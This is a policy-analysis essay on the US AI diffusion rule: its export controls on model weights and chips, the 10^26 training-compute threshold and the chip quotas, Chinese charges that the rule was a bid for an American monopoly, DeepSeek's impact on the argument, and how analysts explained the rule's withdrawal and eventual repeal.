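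The chip controls did more than the weight control to limit who could train such a model. Validated operators had to promise not to train a controlled model outside the United States and the listed allies, or for a customer from elsewhere, without permission from BIS. Companies in allied countries that bought chips under the licence exception had to promise not to rent them out for that purpose either. Chinese commentators who concentrated on chips were therefore looking at the stronger evidence for a bid for monopoly.

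The claim that the dangers would arise with any holder is only partly true. It is true of theft, and BIS conceded that some risk of theft remained even with a vetted user in an allied country that had sound export controls. An American laboratory that kept its weights in the United States needed no license, so the weights control set no security standard for it, however poor its protection was. The control looks one-sided because BIS was writing export regulations, and other laws would have to deal with theft inside the country.

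The claim fails for the military danger, at least from Washington's point of view, because a worry about foreign armed forces does not arise when the holder of the weights is American. A Chinese official has no reason to find this reassuring. The two governments may well agree on what an army could do with a powerful model and disagree only about whose army is the threat, so arguing about whether the danger is genuine will not settle their disagreement.

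### An open aim is not a pretext

American officials would still have agreed with critics that Washington wanted to keep its lead in AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the government's first duty was "to preserve, protect and extend American AI leadership", above all against strategic competitors, Good Morning America reported. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, he said that American AI should benefit people around the world and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

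American analysts described the rule in similar terms. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the diffusion rule and a related rule on chip factories as a joint effort to reinforce the American lead by cutting off China's access to advanced computing. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the diffusion rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the market that will produce the most powerful systems.

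One difficulty with the charge of pretext is that a pretext hides the real reason, and US officials stated their wish to lead in the rule, in the press release and to reporters. The remaining accusation is that officials did not really believe in the dangers, or would have written the same control without them. Nothing in the rule's text shows either, and BIS's failure to cite tests of particular models is only weak evidence for either.

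Wanting to lead is also different from wanting a monopoly. To show that the control was a bid for monopoly, a critic has to show that it would have left nobody else with frontier models, which is hard given how BIS treated allies and open models.

### Allies and open models

The most obvious objection to the monopoly charge is that the rule exempted companies from allied countries. A French or South Korean company could receive controlled weights without a licence and train its own controlled models. At most, the rule would have created a privilege shared by nineteen places, which is closer to a cartel than a monopoly.

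Defenders of the charge can reply that the exemption removed only the government's barrier, and an American developer could still refuse to share its weights with a French company. BIS also wrote the list of allies and could change it. It required American companies with worldwide validated status to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States, so the arrangement favoured America even within the group. These replies support a charge that the United States would dominate an alliance, but not that it would hold the models alone. If "monopoly" means what Lu and Cai mean by it, a joint effort with allies to control a resource, the objection is much weaker, but so is the accusation that the United States wanted frontier AI for itself.

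The rule's treatment of open models is harder to explain as a bid for monopoly. Any American laboratory was free to publish the weights of its best model, which would have made them available to everyone, including China. A government determined to keep frontier AI at home would have restricted publication first. Critics can answer that BIS expected the leading companies to withhold their weights for commercial reasons, and BIS did judge that the developers of the most advanced closed models held them closely. Still, BIS was relying on private companies to preserve a supposed national monopoly, and any one of them could have ended it by publishing its weights.

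A strong foreign open model would have loosened the control, but this matters less. Washington would have conceded little, because there is nothing left to monopolise once a rival has published an equally good model.

### What the opposition of American companies shows

Leading American technology companies disliked the rule, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry quoted their complaints with approval. These complaints are hard to reconcile with the charge that the rule was meant to secure an American monopoly, since the companies that stood to profit should have welcomed it.

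However, the complaints were mainly about hardware. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), which the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF wrote a few days before the rule came out, calls the draft "overdesigned, yet underinformed" and objects to its country caps and its licences for semiconductors. Ken Glueck, who predicted that China would take over the market, worked for Oracle, which sells cloud computing. Sellers of chips and computing power lose money when the government limits who can buy from them. The developer of a closed model loses much less from a ban on sending out weights that it did not intend to send out, and may gain if the ban also binds its competitors. The hardware companies' anger is therefore little evidence of who benefited from the weights control.

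The opposition to the rule is also weak evidence of the government's motive. ITIF accepted that Washington should limit Chinese and Russian military use of American technology, and its main complaint was that the rule put American leadership at risk. The *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* by IAPS, a think tank that wanted a strong replacement for the rule, recommends steering the distribution of American computing power to preserve the country's lead. Critics and supporters in Washington disagreed about how to stay ahead, and hardly anyone argued that the United States should not try. The opposition does refute one version of the charge, that the technology industry wrote the rule for its own profit, but it remains possible that the state sought national advantage and the companies thought its methods were bad.

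### The burden on third countries

American developers rarely gave closed weights to Chinese customers anyway, so the control mainly burdened others. Companies in India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia had more to lose, because an American developer might have agreed to a deal with them. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) found it surprising that BIS restricted top-end chips for countries that the United States does not consider adversaries, and the control on weights is surprising for the same reason.

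A bank in São Paulo might want a model's weights so that it could run the model on its own machines, keep its customers' data there, and carry on if the developer raised prices or closed its account. An American company could still have run the model for the bank inside Brazil. That would have addressed the bank's concern about its data, but the company could still have switched the service off. BIS said it would prohibit validated operators from offering API access only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States. That is a considerable assurance, but it left the decision to the US government.

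This weakens the idea that the control was an attack on China, as the Foreign Ministry's phrase about malicious suppression implied. It supports the monopoly charge a little, because a monopolist restricts everybody and not just its main rival. A defender of the charge can add that turning a habit into a legal duty matters, because without the control, an American developer short of money might have sold a copy of its weights to a foreign investor, and its competitors might then have had to offer the same. The control would have stopped the first sale. But a government worried about theft would also want to stop that sale, since each additional copy is another target.

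### Real dangers and mixed motives

The dangers BIS named can be real even though American companies profit from the remedy. IAPS calls the theft of model weights a "compute shortcut" for adversaries. A thief who copies the weights gets a trained model without owning the chips used to train it, and so avoids the chip controls entirely. Anyone who believes those controls protect the United States has a good reason to guard the weights, whatever the effect on American market share.

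The example also shows why the two motives are hard to separate. A stolen model strengthens a rival, which is both a security problem and a competitive one. Looking for one true motive is probably a mistake. It is more useful to find cases where a concern with misuse and a concern with leadership would have led BIS to write different rules.

BIS would not let a validated operator store the weights in India, even in a well-guarded data centre. If it had cared only about careless holders, it would have allowed this. The refusal suggests that BIS was seeking American leadership or political alignment, or that it distrusted the Indian government's hold over the company. BIS did let Chinese researchers with permanent jobs at American laboratories keep working with the weights. It would have hesitated to do so if it had been thinking only of leaks, but letting them continue makes sense if it wanted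 those laboratories to keep their staff and stay ahead. The freedom to publish weights is evidence against a monopoly motive, though not clearly evidence for a safety motive.

Together, these choices fit a government that feared misuse, also wanted its country's companies to stay ahead, and compromised somewhat on each aim for the sake of the other, not one that used safety merely as a cover.

### What the control would have done

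A critic can argue from the control's effects without making any claim about motive. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University takes this approach to American technology in general. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* summarises an article Cai published in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, as arguing that the dominance of American companies at every level of technology is bad for countries around the world. If that is right, the criticism holds even if officials in Washington were sincerely afraid of nerve gas.

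The case for reading the weights control as a bid for monopoly, judged by its effects, is fairly persuasive for the middle group of countries. If the control had lasted and the best models had stayed closed and American, companies in most of the world would have used frontier AI only as customers, and BIS's chip quotas would have made it difficult for them to build their own. The argument is much weaker for the allies, who could hold and train such models, and for China, whose companies already lacked the weights.

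It also assumes that the best closed models would stay well ahead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model and published the weights on 20 January, a week after BIS announced the rule. *Silent Saboteurs*, a study of the assumptions behind US policy by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes how Washington swung within that week from extreme confidence to doubting that the United States could keep its primacy. R1 had greatly lowered the barrier to the spread of AI worldwide, and the weights control did not apply to it because anyone could download it.

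## Was the compute threshold a safety line or a way to keep others behind?

The threshold of 10^26 training operations began as a safety measure, but BIS combined it with chip quotas meant to keep data centres in most countries about a year behind the frontier. The quotas support the Chinese reading better than the threshold does. DeepSeek's R1 posed a problem for both the threshold and the quotas, because the company had trained it with so little computing power. Even if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights secret, the control on model weights would not have covered them.

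### Counting operations instead of testing models

There is no agreed test of how dangerous a model is, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But a developer can calculate the number of training operations before training starts. BIS and the government's technical experts settled on this number as "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model" (quoted in the law firm Gibson Dunn's note *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). BIS observed that progress in AI had come partly from large increases in computing power and training data.

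The research group Epoch AI offers a rough check on the proxy. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, estimating each one's compute from the pattern among the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true number was 1.0 × 10^24. The model performed as if it had used more than four times as much compute as it did.

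Compute therefore tracks performance fairly well among models of similar age, but less well when a developer is unusually efficient. The link weakens over longer periods because training methods improve, so Epoch left less efficient models out of its comparison.

### Where the number came from

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks, and from owners of very large computing clusters. BIS described the background in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

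Press reports often misstated the threshold, which is a total of 10^26 operations over the whole of training. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), gave it as 10^26 operations per second, a speed far beyond any computer. The Chinese technology site Laoyaoba repeated the error in its translation of the story.

The same story reported that supporters of the threshold admitted it was an imperfect starting point and that critics called it arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. The European Union's AI law set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which already covered some systems in use. The two governments were worried about similar dangers, so the gap suggests that neither had found a level at which danger begins.

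A reporting threshold can be crude, since a developer whose harmless model crosses it only has to fill in some forms. BIS used the same number to decide which models most of the world's companies would probably not be allowed to hold, and a mistake there does more harm. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS announced the diffusion rule, so for most of the short time the rule existed, the number no longer served its original purpose.

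BIS also left out a part of Biden's order that dealt more directly with weapons, a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. BIS warned about such models in the diffusion rule but applied a single threshold of 10^26 to everything. It may have thought a lower threshold pointless because researchers publish many biological models, and published weights were exempt. Still, if biological weapons had been the main worry behind the threshold, BIS would probably have kept the lower figure or explained why it didn't.

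### Why BIS left smaller models alone

BIS did not control models below the 10^26 threshold because it thought a control would not work. In 赛迪智库's translation, BIS explains that the weights of such models were already stored around the world and that buyers could get similar models from foreign sources. This reasoning is about availability and leaves open whether the smaller models were safe.

BIS set the threshold just above the compute used to train any existing model. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* (2025), an AI policy newsletter article about a draft of the rule dated 10 December 2024, reported that nobody was thought to have trained a model above the threshold yet. According to Epoch AI, the first model to exceed it was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025.

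A respectable safety argument supports drawing the line there. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. If so, a government has reason to be careful about models more advanced than any yet built, because nobody has been able to test them.

But the threshold also separated the leading American laboratories from everyone else. In Epoch's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, the only two estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training are American. The largest Chinese entry, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, is estimated at about 3.6 × 10^25, roughly a third of the threshold, and the largest from the French company Mistral at 2.1 × 10^25. The threshold's position is equally consistent with guarding against unknown dangers and with protecting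 the American lead, so it doesn't show which BIS intended.

### How much computing it takes

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, scores 15,832, according to an estimate that Transformer cites. That score corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training.

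A cluster of 40,000 H100s could therefore perform about 4 × 10^19 operations per second if every chip were always busy. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. At 40 percent utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, the cluster performs about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations after 6.3 million seconds, or a little over ten weeks.

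DeepSeek needed far less computing power for V3, the model from which it developed R1. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. BIS's formula puts the total at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. The cluster of 40,000 H100s could have done that many operations in two and a half days.

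### The quotas

BIS restricted the middle group of countries, but the smallest buyers there needed no licence. After notifying BIS, a company could import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s. With the chips from one year's allowance, it would have needed nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations.

Larger purchases counted against a national total of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which BIS could double for a country whose government gave it assurances. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that the basic allowance was the same for India and the Solomon Islands. An equal allowance makes some sense if the worry is a single dangerous cluster, which would be equally dangerous in either country. But as a limit on what a country's economy could do with AI, it was much harsher on India.

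Companies with validated status could have much more, because BIS gave each of them a separate allowance in each country where it was approved, on top of the national total. The allowances in the full schedule in AGORA's copy rise every quarter until 2027, and each figure covers all the chips a company could have installed by that date, not just new purchases. The last two columns below show the H100 arithmetic for three points in the schedule.

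| Period | Allowance (million units) | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10^26 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 633 | About 40,000 | 10 weeks |
| January to March 2026 | 1,899 | About 120,000 | 3.5 weeks |
| 2027 | 5,064 | About 320,000 | 9 days |

An approved Indian company could have reached the threshold from the start, and by 2027 it could have done so in little more than a week. The separate promise not to train a controlled model outside the United States and the listed allies without permission would have stopped it, so the quotas must have had some purpose other than keeping it below the threshold.

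### One generation behind

BIS stated the purpose fairly openly. It had studied how large the biggest training clusters were likely to become over three years, and set the allowances so that approved companies' clusters would be about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models. It said it was publishing a schedule so that companies could plan ahead and the United States could reduce the risk of the newest models and largest clusters spreading without restraint.

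This is the best evidence in the rule that Washington wanted to keep others behind. Few Chinese officials would have noticed it in 赛迪智库's translation, where the clusters "differ by" (相差) about twelve months or a generation, with no word for "behind". American readers found it more easily. Harithas (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS, predicted that ambitious countries in the middle group would resent being "deliberately kept a generation behind".

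The leaked draft stated the aim more bluntly. Transformer quotes it as saying that "only a select group of foreign entities and destinations" would have access to the most advanced American weights or to the clusters needed to train such models. In the corresponding sentence of the final rule, as 赛迪智库 translated it, the aim is for weights to be stored abroad only under strict security and for large clusters to be built where the risk of diversion or misuse is fairly low. BIS rewrote the aim but kept the quotas for approved companies. A critic can reasonably suspect that the draft stated the aim more honestly, though officials also revise drafts because the first wording was wrong.

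The planned growth of the quotas also suggests that BIS wanted to keep others behind the frontier. It planned to let the cap rise eightfold in two years, on the assumption that the frontier would have moved further ahead by then. If BIS had believed that clusters above a certain size were dangerous, it could have kept the cap at that size. The schedule did not depend on the results of safety tests of the newest models. For the years after 2027, BIS intended to consider national security needs, geopolitics and the development of the AI industry.

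The gap might also have been wider than a year. Transformer calculated that the schedule implied clusters roughly tripling in size each year, while Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year. The two rates are not quite comparable, because developers can also increase training compute by running the same cluster for longer. But BIS had fixed the schedule in advance, so approved companies would have fallen further behind if the frontier had moved faster than BIS expected.

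A defender of BIS can answer that a cautious government would want a delay, since BIS had argued for a slow spread that left time to study each generation of models. On this view, the cap has to follow the frontier because the unknown dangers are there. BIS also told the middle group that its companies could still build any model short of the frontier and enjoy the economic benefits. This was a real concession, but it also confirmed that the frontier was off limits to them.

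Safety does not easily explain which companies had to wait. French and South Korean companies did not, though BIS had no evidence that they would handle a new kind of model more carefully than an Indian company that met all of BIS's security requirements. BIS did restrict companies from the United States and the listed allies that wanted worldwide validated status. They could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there, down from 10 percent in the draft.

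So BIS did intend to keep most countries behind, and the only real dispute is about why. The evidence fits a wish to preserve a lead somewhat better than it fits caution alone. But it fits the Chinese complaint less neatly, because BIS did not design the twelve-month gap for China, whose companies had no allowance at all. Countries like India, Brazil and Poland would have spent that period a generation behind, and a one-year lead over them, shared with eighteen allies, is far from a monopoly.

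### A line that open models could move

BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which allowed the threshold, in ArentFox Schiff's phrase, to "float upwards". The exemption is hard to justify if the threshold marks a level of danger. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen does not become harmless when a rival publishes a better one, even if nobody has a reason to steal it any more. The control would cover only closed models that were ahead of the best open one, and in January 2025 those belonged mostly to American companies.

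The exemption also gave foreign laboratories some influence over the American threshold, though less than it seems. BIS said in its explanation that it would exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one. But under the note that would have had legal force, the exemption would have depended on how the operations used to train the closed model compared with those needed to match the open one.

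If a Chinese laboratory published an excellent model and a method that let others match it using 4 × 10^24 operations, the note would exempt closed models trained with fewer than 4 × 10^24. BIS did not control those models in the first place, so the threshold would stay at 10^26. An open model, however good it was, could therefore loosen the control only if matching it took more than 10^26 operations.

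R1 took relatively little computing power to train. If an American company had spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a closed model that was worse than R1, the model would have been exempt under BIS's explanation but not under the note. The company could have asked BIS for a ruling, and BIS might well have followed its explanation, since controlling a model worse than a free one is pointless. Under the note as written, though, only open models trained with enormous computing power could move the threshold, and American chip controls made such models especially hard for Chinese laboratories to train.

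### What DeepSeek did to the argument

Chinese legal scholarship on compute thresholds as a regulatory tool is hard to find, but the idea was familiar in Beijing. According to the Associated Press story, China's government was considering measuring computing power to decide which AI systems needed safeguards. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, though it gave no number. It would therefore have been awkward for China to object to thresholds as such, and its Commerce and Foreign Ministries did not do so in January 2025.

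Chinese scientists wrote more about whether computing power decides who leads in AI. The prominent computer scientist Li Guojie (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, an essay on the paths open to AI after DeepSeek, argues that the company broke two "superstitions": that AI can be developed only with massive computing power and investment, and that an advantage in chipmaking amounts to hegemony in AI. He cites the 17 percent fall in Nvidia's share price in a single day as a sign of the shock. In the new period he describes, developers still increase computing power, but they do so "rationally" and improve algorithms and data first.

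Western critics used DeepSeek more directly to argue against compute thresholds. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, argued that regulators who rely mainly on compute may miss how AI systems affect people, and that the next breakthrough might not come from the largest models. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that European policymakers were considering changing their own threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used only a third of the compute needed to reach even that threshold.

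The criticism is strong if the threshold was meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones. DeepSeek had shown that a model trained with far less compute than the threshold could compete with the best American products, so an equally capable closed model below the threshold could have been exported anywhere without a licence. The criticism is weaker against BIS's more modest claim that compute is a reasonable proxy. A proxy can fail for one unusually efficient developer and still work for most others, and BIS could have lowered the threshold or added a capability test.

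More computing power still makes models more capable. Once an efficient training method is public, a company with thirty times as many chips can use it to do thirty times as much training. Chinese engineers have not concluded that they can do without chips. In *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究*, a study of China's supply of computing power, Wang Zhihong and colleagues (2026) write that large models place extremely high demands on that supply, and list insecure supply chains and hardware bottlenecks among China's main problems in this area. Companies at the frontier evidently also think more computing power helps, since Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

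However, more compute does not reliably produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it clearly better than smaller competitors. Some people in the field suspected that xAI lacked improvements in method that other labs had made. Those labs were also spending much of their computing power on experiments to find better methods. Such experiments require many chips but do not necessarily produce a model above a threshold, so a quota on chips may restrain a competitor more than a limit on the size of one training run.

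Using DeepSeek to attack the American controls weakens the Chinese complaint about them. If chips no longer decide who leads, the quotas would not have kept India a generation behind, and the alleged harm mostly disappears. The charge about intentions remains, because BIS may have tried to hold others back with a tool that would have worked badly.

### How many models are above the line

Nobody outside the companies knows how many models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of late 2026, because the leading developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. Epoch's list up to mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and speculatively estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It has no number for several other models that may have exceeded 10^26, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2026, the largest training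 run known to Epoch was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

The best available figure is Epoch's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch warned that such numbers could make the threshold difficult to use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research centre GovAI, forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Gibson Dunn had assumed in January 2025 that BIS would raise the threshold over time. If BIS had not changed it, a control written for models that did not yet exist would now apply to perhaps a few dozen, excluding any covered by the exemption for weaker models.

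## How did Chinese analysts explain the rule's withdrawal in May 2025?

Chinese analysts mostly thought the withdrawal changed Washington's method but not its policy of holding China back. They said the diffusion rule had annoyed American companies and friendly governments, so the Trump administration dropped it and turned to measures aimed more directly at China. They wrote almost entirely about chips. The withdrawal also ended the control on model weights, which weakens the case that the control was meant for safety, but it is hard to find a Chinese writer who made that point.

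### What BIS announced

In its press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised to bring American AI to trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". BIS did not mention model weights, or the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks that it had cited four months earlier to justify controlling them.

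The same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend processors and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. China's Commerce Ministry protested. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the American move "a blatant act of unilateralism and bullying" (Bishop 2025: *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*).

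### Eighteen months on the books

The announcement did not change the regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, a law-firm note, pointed out that BIS had published no notice in the Federal Register. BIS had also released two versions of its statement. On the web page it "announced" a rescission, while in a PDF dated one day earlier it "initiated" one.

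The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had told GAO that it had only begun repealing the rule. GAO accepted this, but held that the blanket order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. An American developer that sent controlled weights to a Brazilian company without a licence in early 2026 would therefore have broken the diffusion rule, even though officials had publicly promised not to enforce it.

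BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review that February but withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes the government's regulatory agenda, in which BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the framework.

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 as part of its rule on remote computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it noted that it had never enforced the diffusion rule. It deleted ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for weights. According to Gayed's investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), BIS also deleted the foreign direct product rule for weights, the red flag for cloud providers and the definition of "model weights". Some provisions on chips survived, including a licence exception for chip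 manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### CICIR's explanation

CICIR, the think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, gave the fullest Chinese explanation within days of the announcement, in the essay that summed up American policy as "open source" and "diversion". CICIR (2025) wrote that the Trump administration and the technology giants, led by Nvidia, were extremely dissatisfied with the rule. By its account, they accepted that the rule could partly stop AI technology from spreading to China, but thought it would impose new obligations on American companies, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries into the Chinese camp.

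CICIR saw this quarrel as part of a "great debate" in the United States about overall AI strategy. The administration was collecting public comments on an AI action plan at the time. CICIR followed the argument through months of Reuters and Bloomberg reports, in which opinion moved from amending the rule to scrapping it.

CICIR saw two reasons why BIS had hurried out its guidance on chips just before companies had to start complying with the old rule. One was to fill the gap until a new regulation was ready, so that companies would not be left confused. The other was to show the direction of future policy. Its main conclusion from this was that under Trump, export controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen" (只增不减, literally "only increase, not decrease"). The guidance was nominally about AI chips overseas, but CICIR judged its "China content" (含华量) to be high.

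CICIR's explanation is persuasive but limited. Two of its three reasons match the ones BIS gave, and American critics such as Oracle's Ken Glueck had been making the third, that the rule would drive customers to China, since January. CICIR evidently believed the Americans' stated reasons for dropping the rule. It did not need to uncover a hidden motive, because Kessler had said openly that he wanted to keep the technology from adversaries. The explanation mentions neither safety nor model weights. It also wrongly describes the rule as formally repealed, eighteen months before that happened.

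The forecast has been fairly accurate for chips. In November 2026 BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese companies could use in foreign data centres, and Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though it moves "in fits and starts". In August 2026 the nationalist website Guancha described the past decade similarly, writing in its introduction to an interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, that the pressure had "only intensified" from one administration to the next.

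"Never loosen" is an exaggeration, however. In a July 2026 report for Chinese companies expanding abroad, the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics describes American AI policy since the start of 2026 as a pattern of restriction, relaxation and renewed tightening (限制—放松—再收紧), although some of that relaxation was for American firms.

The forecast was also wrong about model weights, at least on paper. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the presumption of denial for Chinese companies, and it never issued another general rule on weights, though it did restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026. The loosening made little difference to Chinese companies, because American developers seldom supplied them with closed weights anyway. That may be why CICIR concentrated on Huawei's chips when it looked for signs of what Washington would do next.

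### "Only excuses"

China Daily was more suspicious than CICIR. Its editorial of 18 May, *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025), said the rule would have blocked AI development in the rest of the world and made progress in the technology "a privilege of the US". That comes close to the monopoly charge, though the editorial described the three groups of countries only in terms of who could buy chips. It dismissed Washington's reasons for scrapping the rule as "only excuses", meant to overcome American companies' opposition to new restrictions.

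These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the rule was designed to make AI an American privilege, Washington gave up much of that privilege by scrapping it. China Daily also reported that the rule had met strong opposition in the United States and abroad, including from some American allies, which makes the official reasons easier to believe. The newspaper made a better point about who benefited. Dropping the quotas helped buyers in India or Saudi Arabia, while the older restrictions on selling advanced chips to China stayed in force, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* confirms.

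The China Academy (2025), an English-language outlet for Chinese commentary, explained the change by asking why Washington should not "drop the pretense" and target China directly. The pretense seems to be that Biden's controls were general. The China Academy contrasts those controls, which had technical thresholds and several classes of country, with a blunter policy based on whether a chip or a customer is Chinese. The argument does not depend on whether the Biden administration believed in the dangers it named, though the phrase alone could be read as an accusation that safety had been a pretext.

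Its main evidence was President Trump's tour of the Gulf that month. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had all been subject to controls under Biden. Now Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new company backed by the Saudi state. Humain planned to install hundreds of thousands of advanced chips over five years, starting with a supercomputer that would use 18,000. The China Academy thought the aim was to fill the Gulf with American technology and leave no room for China's. It called the spread of a single American standard for chips, cloud services and software a "higher-dimensional form of control".

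Chinese scholars kept to this line as the policy developed. In March 2026 Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* described a "dual-track approach", in which Washington reviewed chip sales more strictly while promoting exports of complete packages of American AI technology. This is a serious complaint, and in some ways more plausible than the monopoly charge, but it is about making other countries dependent rather than about monopoly. A government that sells a Saudi company hundreds of thousands of its best chips also helps that company train its own models.

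### A translation dated 19 May

While these writers were explaining the rule's withdrawal, 赛迪智库, the think tank under the industry ministry, circulated a Chinese translation of the rule. The translation is dated six days after the withdrawal was announced but doesn't mention it, probably because the work was already under way. The original fills 41 pages of the Federal Register and may have taken weeks to translate.

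The document was the fifteenth issue of the year in a numbered series and the 690th overall, so it was a routine product rather than a special briefing. Its distribution list uses 报, the term for reporting upwards, for the ministry's leaders and 送, the term for sending across or down, for everybody else. About five of its pages deal with the weights control, and the Commerce Ministry also hosts a copy. This is good evidence that the Chinese bureaucracy thought the rule, including its weights control, worth knowing in detail, but it does not show how officials interpreted the rule. 赛迪智库 described the aim as stronger American control over chips and models, a description BIS would probably have accepted, and the distribution list does not prove that any minister read the document.

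### A new administration with other priorities

The simplest alternative to the theory that a pretext was dropped is that the government had changed. Five days before the announcement, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the rule as a balance between controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. The new administration wanted something simpler. It had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the source of the 10^26 threshold.

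President Trump also worried less about the spread of strong models. When asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he called it "a very good development, not a bad development" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2025). Since he welcomed a powerful Chinese model that anyone could download, he had little reason to fight for a control on closed American models.

Several Chinese scholars explain Trump's policy similarly. In *排他性思路违背全球AI发展潮流*, a Global Times commentary apparently written before the diffusion rule was withdrawn, Zhang and Li argue that both American parties want to contain China but that Trump also wants to free companies from regulation at home. They cite the revoked executive order as an example. On that view, a president could dislike the diffusion rule because it burdens American business and still be as hostile to China as the people who wrote it.

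Lu and Cai, who had credited the Biden administration with caring about AI safety, call Trump's approach "de-ethicised" (去伦理化), saying it puts innovation first and keeps regulation to a minimum. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), in *从技术到权力*, cite a comparison of American policy texts that found more confrontation and less interest in governance in Trump's second term. The contrast these scholars draw suggests that the Biden administration had meant at least some of what it said, and none of them treats the withdrawal as proof that it had been insincere.

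In September 2025, the Chinese lawyers Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 管制前沿*, a guide for clients of the law firm Han Kun, that American controls on AI had developed from purely technical restrictions into a geostrategic tool. They were describing the whole system of controls, including the chip controls that remained after the rule's withdrawal.

### From the withdrawal to the motive

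A critic could still argue from the withdrawal that BIS's warning about model weights was a pretext. In January BIS had warned that a single leak of advanced weights could do extreme damage. In May it stopped enforcing its only general control on sending such weights abroad, and it did not say how it would prevent the damage instead. On this view, officials who believed the warning would hardly have done that.

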